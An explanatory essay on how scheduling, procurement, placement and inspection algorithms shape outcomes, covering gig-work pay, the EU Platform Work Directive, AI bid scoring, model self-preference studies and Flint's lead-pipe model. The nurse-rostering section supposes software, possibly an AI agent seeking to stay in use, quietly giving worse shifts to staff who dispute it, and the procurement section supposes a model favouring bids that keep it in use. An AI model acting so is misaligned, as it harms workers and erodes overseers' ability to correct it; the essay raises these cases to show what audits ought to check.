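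On platforms that send individual jobs to workers, the same software may both assign the work and set the pay. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns and colleagues analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the United Kingdom. After Uber introduced a new system of variable pricing, drivers' pay fell and the company's share rose. Drivers also spent more time waiting for jobs, and inequality between them increased. The drivers had volunteered their data and may not be typical, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. But the analysis revealed changes that a single driver, looking at one trip at a time, would have had trouble proving.

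Assignments also determine who gets to practise. A firm might have two technicians, one who repairs a certain boiler fault in 50 minutes and another who takes 60 but would become a minute faster with every five such repairs. The second would catch up after 50 repairs, which would take 275 minutes longer in total, less than five hours, than if the first had done them. Software that minimises today's labour time will send every such job to the first technician, so the second will never get that practice. A year later, the first will still be faster in the software's records, and the choice will still look right.

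Experimental evidence suggests that one assignment can affect later ones. For *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), the economist Amanda Pallais gave short data-entry jobs to 952 randomly selected workers on an online marketplace. Inexperienced workers who got one of these jobs did substantially better at finding work afterwards than those who didn't. The jobs gave them, among other things, a record that other employers could see.

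A system can pay one group less even if it doesn't use the trait that defines the group. *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (Cook, Diamond and colleagues, 2021) found that male Uber drivers in the United States earned about 7% more per hour than female drivers, although the system for assigning and pricing trips didn't use gender. Differences in drivers' experience, where they drove and how fast they drove explained the gap. Drivers who had completed more than 2,500 trips earned 14% more per hour than those with fewer than 100.

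Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti found in *Peers at Work* (2009) that supermarket cashiers worked faster when a highly productive colleague joined the shift, particularly if that colleague could see them. A roster based only on the number of cashiers ignores the effect of who works together.

Schedules also influence who stays. At Gap, overall retention didn't change, but experienced sales staff were more likely to remain in the stores with steadier schedules. Williams and colleagues think this probably explains much of the gain in productivity. With less steady schedules, a store could lose the people who know it best even if its staffing numbers don't change.

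### Staff who notice faults

Those people are often the ones who can tell when a system is wrong. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County resisted faulty scores because they had other information about the family. Similarly, a nurse who has spent years on one ward knows things about its patients and equipment that a nurse booked through an app for a single shift doesn't.

For *Uber for Nursing* (2024), Katie Wells and Funda Ustek Spilda interviewed 29 nurses and nursing assistants who found shifts through such apps. Some described starting work at unfamiliar hospitals with little or no orientation. On some apps, workers competed for shifts by offering to work for less pay. The interviews can't show how common this is or whether patients were harmed. But a nurse who doesn't know where the supplies are is unlikely to notice if the ward's staffing target is too low.

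In a more worrying hypothetical case, a system's assignments would gradually thin out the staff best able to question it. Suppose 10 of a hospital's 40 nurses regularly dispute the roster, and the software's objectives include reducing the time managers spend on disputes. It can do this by giving those nurses fewer or less convenient shifts, without any single roster looking like retaliation. If 30% of them then leave each year, instead of the usual 10%, about three of the ten will remain after three years, rather than about seven.

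The rosters alone wouldn't show whether the cause was a careless formula, a vindictive manager or an AI agent trying to remain in use. The Gap trial, Schneider and Harknett's surveys and the OECD survey weren't designed to detect such an effect, so they offer little evidence either way.

The nearest documented case is in Italy, where the delivery company Deliveroo used to give couriers with better attendance statistics earlier access to the weekly booking calendar, so the others chose from whatever shifts were left. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) recounts that a Bologna court ruled this unlawful in 2020 because the system penalised workers who missed a shift even when they were ill or on strike. Because the software treated all late cancellations alike, it pushed people who had joined a strike towards the back of the booking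 queue without needing to identify them as strikers.

The ruling shows that an attendance rule can work against collective protest, but not that couriers who criticised the software left, or that Deliveroo became less able to find the software's faults. An employer could check whether critics are leaving by comparing the hours and departure rates of staff who challenged the roster with those of similar staff who didn't.

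### Placing refugees where they can find work

The same combination of prediction and optimisation can also benefit the people it assigns. Resettlement agencies decide which town each refugee family will live in, which can affect whether the adults find work. In *Improving Refugee Integration Through Data-Driven Algorithmic Assignment*, Kirk Bansak and colleagues (2018) trained models on past arrivals to predict each person's chance of employment in each location. They then used an optimiser to assign families in a way that raised the expected employment rate without exceeding any location's capacity.

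Two imaginary families, each with one adult looking for work, show where the gain comes from. Two towns have room for one family each.

| | Chance of a job in the port | Chance of a job in the market town |
|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | 50% | 40% |
| Family 2 | 45% | 15% |

If officials start with family 1 and give it the better town, the expected number of jobs is 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65. Swapping the families raises it to 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85, an improvement that an official handling one family at a time could easily miss. But the swap lowers family 1's chance of a job from 0.50 to 0.40, and the family probably won't find out.

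Bansak and colleagues applied their method to past arrivals in the United States and Switzerland. In the American data, it raised the predicted share of refugees employed within 90 days from 34% to 48%. In the Swiss data, it raised predicted employment in the third year from 15% to 26%.

These gains are a model's estimates, because nobody moved the refugees to the towns the algorithm picked. An optimiser tends to select options whose benefits its model overestimates, so real gains may be smaller. If the algorithm sent many people with the same skills to one town, employers there might also have fewer openings than expected. *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani and colleagues, 2021) describes Annie, a program that the American agency HIAS began using in 2018. Although the agency was already using Annie, the paper's estimate that it raises employment by 22% to 38% also comes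 from applying it to past cases.

Switzerland has distributed asylum seekers among its cantons largely without regard to their languages. In *Language Roulette*, Daniel Auer (2018) used this to show that people had better chances of finding work if they were placed where they already knew the local language. This supports the algorithm's premise that location matters, but it doesn't measure the benefit of using the algorithm. To measure that, an agency would have to choose at random which refugees to place by algorithm and which to place in the usual way, then compare the share of each group that found work. In 2018, Switzerland's migration authority announced a pilot to make such a comparison.

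Even if these programs were proven to raise employment, a job within 90 days may be a poor one, and a family may care more about living near relatives. Still, the programs maximise something that most refugees want, whereas the restaurant's optimiser counts workers' time only when the restaurant has to pay for it.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is the most detailed attempt so far to give workers rights over this kind of software. If a platform controls someone's work, the directive presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to figures that Simet and Bacciarelli cite.

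Its rules on algorithms cover systems that "take or support" significant decisions, including those about access to assignments, earnings, working time and training. A platform can't avoid the rules just by having an employee approve each result, and only a human may suspend or dismiss someone. The platform must tell workers which main factors the system considers and how much each one counts. Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision and request a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks.

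That last rule responds to a real problem. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and the platforms later cleared nearly half of them of wrongdoing. But a platform that sends a courier fewer and fewer jobs may never need to close the account. The directive's preamble addresses this by listing "the lack of a decision" among the things workers can ask a platform to explain. The binding article mentions only decisions, so courts may have to settle how far the right extends to jobs the software never offered.

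Some provisions address patterns as well as individual cases. Platforms must evaluate at least every two years how automated decisions affect workers, including whether they are treated equally, and must involve workers' representatives. Platforms may not process personal data to predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as taking collective action. That would rule out a system built to identify likely strikers. But Deliveroo's booking system made no such prediction, so a similar case would probably depend on the evaluation or on discrimination law.

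The directive also leaves out most workplaces in this field. It applies to platforms that organise individuals' work at a customer's request, so it doesn't cover a clothing chain or hospital that uses software to schedule its own employees.

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that about ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that hadn't published a draft.

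In Germany, the Bundesrat, which represents the states, called on the federal government to produce a bill in time. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports the Bundesrat's suggestion that food-delivery platforms be required to employ their couriers directly instead of using subcontractors. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026) reports union warnings that some other countries plan new laws that would weaken their existing labour laws, although the directive forbids governments from using it to reduce existing protection.

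On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for being late with a different directive. Until national laws change, a courier in Berlin generally can't enforce the new rights directly against a private platform. Regulators already have some older powers. In August 2026, the Dutch authorities fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers.

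## How ranking suppliers directs money in procurement

A company that loses a public contract can usually challenge the award, but it can only challenge decisions it knows about. Buyers settle much of the result before anyone submits a bid, so an AI system that helps with those early steps can shift spending from one supplier to another without awarding any contracts itself.

### From specification to renewal

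A hospital that needs a new cleaning contractor begins with a specification, which describes the work and sets conditions for bidders. A language model that drafts the specification from old contracts may copy a requirement for five years' experience in hospitals, which rules out newer firms that could do the job. The model may also suggest how much weight to give price and quality.

The hospital then looks for suppliers. In an open tender any firm can bid, but for smaller purchases buyers often invite only a few. An AI agent searching the web will find companies with detailed websites more easily than those that get their work by word of mouth. When the agent cuts its results to a shortlist of five, the firms it drops probably won't hear about it, since they hadn't applied.

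When a hospital buys a service, staff or software score the bids, and an official approves the award, usually after seeing the scores. Near the end of the contract, a program may summarise complaints and missed visits. The hospital might invite new bids if the program emphasises three bad weeks, but renew the contract if it averages them over two years.

Losing bidders mostly see the later steps of procurement, but AI is more common in the earlier ones. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) cites a 2025 OECD survey of AI systems in public procurement, in which 54% supported planning before the tender, 31% supported the tender itself, and 4% supported operational work.

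### How six marks change the winner

The hospital scores each bid out of 100, with 60 points for price and 40 for quality:

score = 60 × (lowest price ÷ this bid's price) + 0.4 × quality mark.

| Bid | Price | Price points | Quality mark | Quality points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | £100,000 | 60 | 70 | 28 | 88 |
| Supplier B | £120,000 | 50 | 90 | 36 | 86 |
| Supplier B, marked higher | £120,000 | 50 | 96 | 38.4 | 88.4 |

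A wins by two points. If B's quality mark rises from 90 to 96, B wins by 0.4 and the hospital pays £20,000 more.

Marks of 90 and 96 are both easy to defend. A cleaning plan has no correct mark, two careful assessors could differ by six, and a language model can write a convincing paragraph in support of either. If A complained, a reviewer would check whether 96 was reasonable and would probably find that it was.

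Now suppose a health authority uses the same software for 500 contracts a year, and the software always gives large national firms six marks too many. That adds 2.4 points to their scores. If local firms would otherwise have beaten a national firm by less than 2.4 points in 40 of those contracts, national firms win all 40. At £120,000 each, those contracts are worth £4.8 million a year.

These marking errors all favour national firms, whereas random errors would help them in some contracts and hurt them in others. An authority that wanted this result would normally have to write a rule giving national firms six extra marks and defend it in public. The software in effect sets the same policy without anyone having adopted it.

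Adding a bidder with no chance of winning to the shortlist can also change which of the others gets the contract. Suppose the search turns up supplier C, which bids £75,000 but gets a quality mark of 20. C scores 68 and comes last, but its price is now the lowest, so A's price points fall from 60 to 45 and B's from 50 to 37.5. A's total drops to 73 and B's to 73.5, so B wins even though its quality mark is still 90.

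### The Veterans Affairs contract list

In 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used language models to help decide which contracts to end. ProPublica obtained the code and its list of flagged contracts, and published its findings that June.

A presidential order in February had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had about 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, wrote the tool for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk then ran. He started work on 17 March and finished a first version on his second day. The tool marked which contracts were "munchable", meaning the VA could cancel them.

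It showed an older OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters (about 2,500 words) of each document. The model first extracted details such as the contract's value, then judged whether the work directly supported patient care and whether VA staff could do it themselves. The instructions didn't explain how the VA operates or which contracts the law requires.

The model gave about 1,100 contracts a value of $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected these figures, and the actual values were available in public databases. The model's errors of judgement were harder to correct from records. It flagged internet service for VA offices because it was several steps removed from patient care. It also flagged the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, because it found no details of the contract and treated the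 work as administrative. Missing information counted against the contract, as it did against people who never answered a Robodebt letter.

ProPublica also analyzed the prompts and found that the developers' only clarifications based on past errors dealt with cases where the model hadn't flagged enough contracts. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough.

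Lavingia said he gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The department likewise described several rounds of review by contracting experts and senior staff. But many employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Earlier that year, before Lavingia arrived, some had only hours to defend a contract, and one email limited the justification to 255 characters.

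It is unknown how much the tool affected which contracts the VA cancelled. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 overall, and Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655. ProPublica confirmed that at least two dozen of the flagged contracts were cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. If the VA had picked 600 of its 76,000 contracts at random, about 16 would have been on the tool's list, so the confirmed overlap doesn't show that the tool determined what the VA cut. The records are poor, though, and the true overlap could be much larger.

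Lavingia published the code online in late March, and contractors wrote to ask how they could keep their contracts. Anyone who read the code could work out that a contract should mention direct patient care in its first 2,500 words.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania has announced a much larger role for AI. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI-generated character, as the minister who would oversee public procurement, and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". The presidential decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella, according to the Tirana Times (2025), so formal authority remained with a person.

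Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's online services portal. Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that it was still technically a chatbot in February 2026. An IT expert said there was no public evidence that it made decisions on its own. In the court case, the actor Anila Bisha says the government used her face and voice for the minister without her consent. The government denies this.

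In May, Brojka wrote that the state IT agency, AKSHI, was expected to buy a different system for procurement, and called the original announcement bordering on public relations. A 2024 change to Albanian law allows AI to help draft requests for bids, support electronic auctions, pause and restart tenders after complaints, and monitor contracts. The law doesn't specify which institution is liable if something goes wrong.

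AKSHI, which developed Diella, has since come under investigation. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. By August, the agency's director and deputy director faced charges, but nobody had been indicted. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

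In November 2026, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government account of the launch, says Diella will supervise technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids, while people will still make the decisions. There is still no public evidence that Diella has influenced any award. But if the government builds what Rama described, Diella will be involved in almost every step before the award. The official who signs could then be in much the same position as the manager who signs the water company's list.

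### AI on both sides of a bid

*Keeping Humans in Command* (Roe, Turnipseed and colleagues, 2026) reports that American federal agencies are testing or using AI for market research, drafting requirements, analysing prices and evaluating proposals. Contractors use similar tools to write their proposals and set their prices. Federal rules require people to choose the supplier, and recent bid protest rulings require the responsible official to make an independent assessment.

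Roe and colleagues worry that officials will increasingly just oversee one machine assessing what another wrote. That would matter more if models systematically scored AI-written text higher, because a company could then improve its chances without improving its offer.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models favor items described by language models, using 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had one description by a person and one by a language model. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, chose which item to recommend. They saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, because some models tend to pick whatever comes first. People also chose between the same pairs, without knowing who had written each description.

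The figures show how often each group chose the item with the AI-written description.

| Item | GPT-4 text: people | GPT-4 text: models | GPT-3.5 text: people | GPT-3.5 text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

One possible explanation is that the AI descriptions are better. People mostly preferred the human text for products, which is evidence against this, but the gap between people's and models' preferences is much smaller for papers and films. Only 13 research assistants took part, six for each type of item, so the human percentages are rough. Laurito and colleagues also suggest that human writing may contain signs of class or nationality that trigger a model's other biases.

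Models may also prefer their own text because it is familiar. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites research by Wataoka and colleagues showing that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Style matters too. In another study the paper cites, rewriting two answers in the same style cut models' preference for their own by a third to a half.

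Żatuchin also reanalysed Laurito and colleagues' data to see whether each model favoured its own writing over that of other models. He adjusted for how appealing each writer's text was to all five models, and for how strongly each chooser favoured AI text in general. After these adjustments, models preferred their own text by 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so the true preference could easily be zero. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a preference of five points. By contrast, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI describes brands, and he discloses that the question bears on his business.

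In the median run that Żatuchin could check, the order of the texts determined the choice for 40% of items. A buyer who asks a model to compare bids should therefore at least repeat each comparison with the order reversed.

### Screening job applications

Shortlisting job candidates resembles procurement more than choosing between films does. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people wrote before AI writing tools were common. They had several models write a new opening summary for each résumé, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the human one.

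After statistical controls for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, the larger models showed a self-preference of 67% to 82%. This figure is the chance that a model chooses its own summary minus the chance that it chooses the human-written one, so 82% means it chooses its own 91 times out of 100. Models often chose their own summary even when human judges thought the human-written one was better.

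Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool contained two versions of each of five candidates' résumés, and the model chose four of the ten for interview. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be chosen, depending on the occupation.

Results were mixed when models compared their own summaries with those of other models. With the same statistical controls, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own over GPT-4o's by 12%, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own. Most of the bias was against human writing, which fits Żatuchin's finding better than it fits the paper's title.

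Telling the models to ignore who had written the text reduced GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61%, and Llama 3.3's from 79% to 30%. Adding two small models to GPT-4o and taking a majority vote cut its bias to 30%, but replacing the small models with two coin tosses would have cut it to 41%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from added noise, which would also make the panel worse at recognising a good candidate.

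None of this is evidence that the models plan to benefit AI. A model that favours familiar phrasing will do so whether or not AI gains anything, and these models readily chose text by competitors' models. If a model did plan to benefit AI, its favouritism should depend on the stakes. For example, it might give two equally good bids the same mark when they are for cleaning, but favour one when the contract would keep that model in use. These experiments didn't test for that. They also used adverts and résumés, and tested models that newer ones have since replaced, so the size of the effect in a real tender today is unknown.

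### The tools that coding agents choose

AI agents that write software already choose suppliers. If a programmer asks one to add a database to a project, the agent picks a product, installs it and writes code that depends on it, often without anyone making a separate purchasing decision. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) reports which products Anthropic's coding agent picked in response to 2,430 open-ended requests, none of which named a product. The tests covered three models, four types of project and 20 categories of tool.

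The researchers could identify a choice in 85% of the responses. The most common choice was to write the feature from scratch instead of using an outside product. This happened in 12 of the 20 categories and made up 12% of all choices. When the researchers repeated the test in mid-2026 with two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, the agent wrote its own code more often. Their firm, Amplifying, concluded that "the biggest competitor is now the model" for products that do little more than wrap a simple function.

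There is a simpler explanation for this than AI taking business for itself. An agent can write a small feature with little effort, while an outside product may involve fees, an account and exposure to another company's outages. The agent may also be repeating what was common in its training data. In a later comparison of Chinese models with Claude, Amplifying found that the same questions produced different choices in English and Chinese, which suggests that choices depend on the wording of a request as well as the merits of the product.

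The studies had no comparison group of programmers choosing for the same projects, so they show what the agents chose but not how much that differed from what programmers would have chosen. Amplifying also has a commercial interest, since it sells software companies measurements of how often agents pick their products and advice on getting picked more often. Suppliers evidently think the agents' choices matter enough to pay for this.

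A research plan, *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), proposes a controlled experiment on the settings files that agents read before each task. These files are one of the main ways programmers steer an agent's choices. According to the plan, an agent that consistently favours one product will install it in many separate projects, spreading its flaws along with its benefits.

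### Compared with human buyers

Human purchasing is a poor benchmark for neutrality. Albania has prosecuted 30 former high officials in corruption cases, according to Brojka. In the AKSHI investigation, prosecutors suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen tenders. Even where nobody breaks the law, competition can be weak. According to the Albanian government, which was defending its own record, 32.3% of public contracts in the EU in 2025 had only one bidder, compared with 23% in Albania. A single bid can have innocent causes, such as a product that only one company makes.

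Compared with that, software with a consistent six-mark bias could still be an improvement. Nobody can threaten or bribe a scoring program, and a buyer can run the same bid through it again with the supplier's name removed. AI can also look for corruption. Brazil's federal comptroller uses a system called Alice to search tenders for signs of fraud.

But a corrupt official usually affects one organisation's contracts, and a company that loses there can still win elsewhere. If hundreds of buyers use the same model, the same firms may lose everywhere, without any payment or conspiracy for an investigator to find. Bribery could also shift to the people who choose the settings and buy the software, a job AKSHI was expected to do in Albania.

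Brojka adds that a model trained on past awards would also learn from the corrupt ones. It could then keep recommending companies that had paid bribes, even after they stopped, and give officials a respectable reason to choose them. She recommends removing suspect tenders from the training data, but this only works for tenders that somebody has already identified as suspect.

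## How maintenance and inspection schedules produce their own evidence

A hidden fault usually enters maintenance records only after somebody looks, just as a buyer can remove corrupt tenders from its training data only if somebody has found them. A program that decides where crews look therefore determines much of what the organisation will know when it draws up the next inspection list.

### How predictive maintenance ranks jobs

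Predictive maintenance software uses past failures, inspection results and sensor readings to estimate which assets will fail soon, so that crews can service them beforehand. It ranks the jobs by expected loss, which is the chance of a failure multiplied by its cost.

The order can depend on whether crews or money run out first. The water company's hospital pipe has an expected loss of £10,000 a year and its estate pipe £6,000. Suppose each takes a week to replace, and the hospital pipe costs £50,000 and the estate pipe £20,000. If crews are scarce, the hospital pipe comes first. If money is scarce, the estate pipe comes first, because each pound spent there avoids 30p of expected loss a year instead of 20p.

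A pipe can stay in the ground without anyone at the company deciding to leave it there. If a pipe has a 3% chance of bursting each year and ranks just below the replacement cut-off for ten years, its chance of bursting in that time is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Over the decade, managers sign ten lists of other pipes to replace, so if this one bursts, an investigator will find no decision to postpone its replacement. The company could print the postponed jobs and their accumulated risk on each list, so that a manager would at least have to sign for the delay.

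### Faults that nobody looks for

Residents report a burst main because it floods the street, but they can't report a buried lead pipe they don't know about. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) named this kind of gap in the data, where a "label" is the recorded outcome that a model learns from. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of bail, where a judge has to release a defendant before the court can learn whether that person will miss the trial.

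Unchecked cases can differ from checked ones even when their records are similar. For example, an engineer may have sent a crew to one pipe because the road above it had sunk, a detail missing from the database. An uninspected pipe of the same age and material is then probably in better condition, and a model that treats the two alike will overestimate the uninspected pipe's risk.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when the person choosing cases knows more than the records contain, the data may only narrow the answer to a range. Getting a single answer requires assuming that the records capture whatever matters about the choice and that every kind of case had some chance of selection. The second assumption is often false. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that cases people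 find very easy to dismiss never enter the data.

Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solved the problem by using the fact that some judges release many more defendants than others. If a lenient judge released 90 of 100 defendants, researchers can observe 90 outcomes. They can remove the 20 defendants the algorithm considers riskiest, as if it had detained them, and compare the remaining 70 with the 70 that a stricter judge released out of 100. This is a fair test if both judges received similar cases. A water company could run a similar test if one of its crews digs almost everywhere and another is selective.

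### Two districts and an urn

The gap can grow if each round's findings guide the next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this for a police officer choosing between two districts. The same mathematics applies to an inspector looking for faults.

1. An urn holds a red ball for each fault on record in district A and a black ball for each one in district B.
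2. Each morning the inspector draws a ball at random, visits the district with that colour, and puts the ball back.
3. If the inspector finds a fault, the urn gains another ball of that colour. Otherwise it stays the same.

Suppose faults are equally common in both districts, but the urn starts with three red balls for A and one black ball for B, perhaps because somebody happened to check A first. The long-run share of visits to A is a random draw from a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 1. On average it is 75%, and there is a 27% chance that it exceeds 90%. The inspector is just as likely to find a fault on a visit to B, but goes there less often, so further inspections don't correct the early lead.

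This happens because the urn records only how many faults the inspector found. An organisation that divided faults by visits would soon notice that the districts were alike. The model therefore illustrates a risk in systems that learn from raw counts.

If the rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Suppose an inspector has a 10% chance of finding a fault in A and an 11% chance in B. If visits were proportional to the faults, the inspector would go to B about 52% of the time. Ensign and colleagues proved that in their urn model B's share instead approaches 100%, because B's balls multiply slightly faster than A's.

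That result concerns the very long run, however. By a rough calculation from the same rules, starting with ten balls of each colour, it would take billions of recorded faults for B to get 90% of the visits. If B's rate were 20%, it would take about 900. With rates as close as 10% and 11%, an early lead would matter much more in practice than the slow drift towards B.

The drift is faster when a system discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in two areas of Oakland, California, starting with 609 and 379 recorded drug incidents, and removed 1% of the records each day. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first area. Within 1,000 simulated days, almost all patrols were going there.

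Reports from residents help because they arrive regardless of where the inspector goes. If the Oakland model gives them the same weight as the officer's own discoveries, the first area's share under the paper's formula is about 60%, much closer to the correct figure. But this calculation assumes that residents everywhere report incidents at the true rate. Reports also don't help with faults that residents can't see.

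The paper's correction discards records from each district in proportion to how often the inspector goes there. The table shows 100 visits when faults are equally common in both districts.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 90 | 10 |
| Faults found, at 20% of visits | 18 | 2 |
| Share of records kept | 10% | 90% |
| Records kept, on average | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The urn now gains balls of both colours at the same rate, so A's lead gradually disappears. Survey statisticians do much the same when they give more weight to people who were less likely to be sampled.

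The correction requires the inspector to choose districts at random, with known probabilities, and to give every district some chance of a visit. The top-K rule violates this condition because a pipe ranked 900th has no chance of selection, which leaves no inspection result to weight. A company could meet the condition by choosing some of its inspections at random, as a holdout.

The correction also requires inspectors to find faults at a rate that reflects how common the faults are. Ensign and colleagues warn that it may not work if inspectors search more thoroughly in one district. Discarding records can also leave predictions noisy, as happened when the researchers applied the correction in simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, although the predictions did centre on the right ratio.

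### Lead pipes in Flint

In 2014, Flint, Michigan, changed its water supply without treating the new water properly, and the water corroded old pipes and carried lead into homes. Officials then had to replace the lead and galvanised steel pipes that connected houses to the mains, but the pipes were buried under people's gardens and officials didn't know which houses had them. Their records included more than 100,000 handwritten index cards, many of them incomplete or wrong.

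*ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that estimates the probability that a home has a hazardous pipe. Its most useful inputs were the home's age, value and location. The method sends replacement crews to the homes with the highest probability and continues until the budget runs out.

The first data were misleading. Officials had started with the homes they had most reason to worry about, such as those with high lead readings or young children. Most were in three neighbourhoods. Crews found lead at 165 of the first 171 homes, or 96%. The team relied partly on these results when it estimated that the city needed 20,600 to 37,100 replacements. Crews eventually found about 13,000 hazardous pipes. The two figures may treat empty homes differently, but digging first where lead seemed likely probably made the problem look bigger than it was.

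Abernethy and colleagues recognised this risk and persuaded officials to collect other evidence. A hydrovac, a truck that loosens soil with water and sucks it up, could expose a pipe for about $250, whereas a replacement crew that found a safe pipe cost $2,500. The researchers used hydrovacs to check a more representative sample of homes and some homes they were particularly unsure about. The inspections also saved money. If 230 of 1,000 homes have safe pipes, inspecting all of them first lowers the cost per replacement from $5,747 to $5,325.

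By September 2017, about 81% of replacement visits had found a hazardous pipe. In a simulation using homes that crews had already checked, the full method raised this to an estimated 98%. In practice, Abernethy and colleagues had wide discretion over inspections but less influence over which homes got replacements, so the model accounts for only part of the city's early success.

The city then brought in the engineering firm AECOM, which set the model's predictions aside. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019) reports that by the end of 2017, crews had checked 8,833 homes and replaced pipes at 6,228, or about 70%. By mid-December 2018, they had checked another 10,531 homes and found hazardous pipes at 1,567, or 15%.

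The fall came partly because there were fewer hazardous pipes than people had thought, and because earlier crews had already worked in the areas with the most lead. But the choice of wards also mattered a great deal. Between January and August, crews dug at 163 homes in the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted the most remaining lead, and found lead at 156. They dug at 1,220 homes in the Second Ward and found it at 46. Moving 100 digs from the Second Ward to the Fifth would have uncovered roughly 90 more hazardous pipes, if the Fifth Ward had enough left to find.

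City leaders had an understandable reason for spreading out the work. Residents complained when crews dug up a neighbour's pipe but not theirs, and Mayor Karen Weaver wanted work in every ward and on every house in selected blocks. AECOM's project manager said residents wouldn't trust a computer model's prediction that their pipes were safe. Weaver also stopped the hydrovac inspections after they missed some lead.

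After campaigners went to court, the city agreed in 2019 to return to the model. Crews had to work through a list of up to 5,200 high-probability addresses before digging almost anywhere else, according to *Flint Safe Water Case Update*, a statement by NRDC, an environmental group that had sued. The researchers said the success rate rose from 15% to 70%, according to *MLive*, a summary of local news coverage by BlueConduit, the company they founded. Another BlueConduit summary gives a success rate of 64% for homes on the list and 3% for homes off it. The company has an interest in the result, but that interest doesn't easily explain the pattern in the 2019 digs.

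The 3% is particularly informative because it comes from Flint's less efficient digs, at homes the model had ranked low. A city that followed the list strictly would never have dug there, so it couldn't have known whether the low rankings were right.

In the end the city checked nearly everyone's pipes. It removed its last known active lead line on 31 July 2026, according to *Governor Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon and state officials mark milestone* (2026), a release from Michigan's environment department, EGLE. Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026) reports that 18,950 of the roughly 31,930 addresses where crews dug had copper pipes. Those residents now know that their pipes are safe, whereas a probability alone would have left them unsure. But the order of digging still mattered, because families in the Fifth Ward kept their lead pipes longer while crews dug up copper elsewhere.

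### Fire stations in New York

New York City used models to help decide where to cut fire services. From 1969 the New York City–RAND Institute, which the city set up with the research organisation RAND, used formulas and simulations, but no machine learning, to study how quickly fire engines reached fires. The city began closing and moving fire companies in 1972, and made further cuts during its financial crisis in 1975. Some closures were in poor areas such as the South Bronx, where fires were already very common.

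One of the institute's formulas says that the average distance an engine travels is roughly proportional to

√(area ÷ number of available engines).

Going from two engines to one therefore raises the distance by 41%, but going from nine to eight raises it by only 6%. By this measure, closing a station does the least harm where many are close together. But a district may have many stations because it has many fires, and then several engines will often be out at once. If five of the nine are busy, losing one of the other four raises the distance by 15%.

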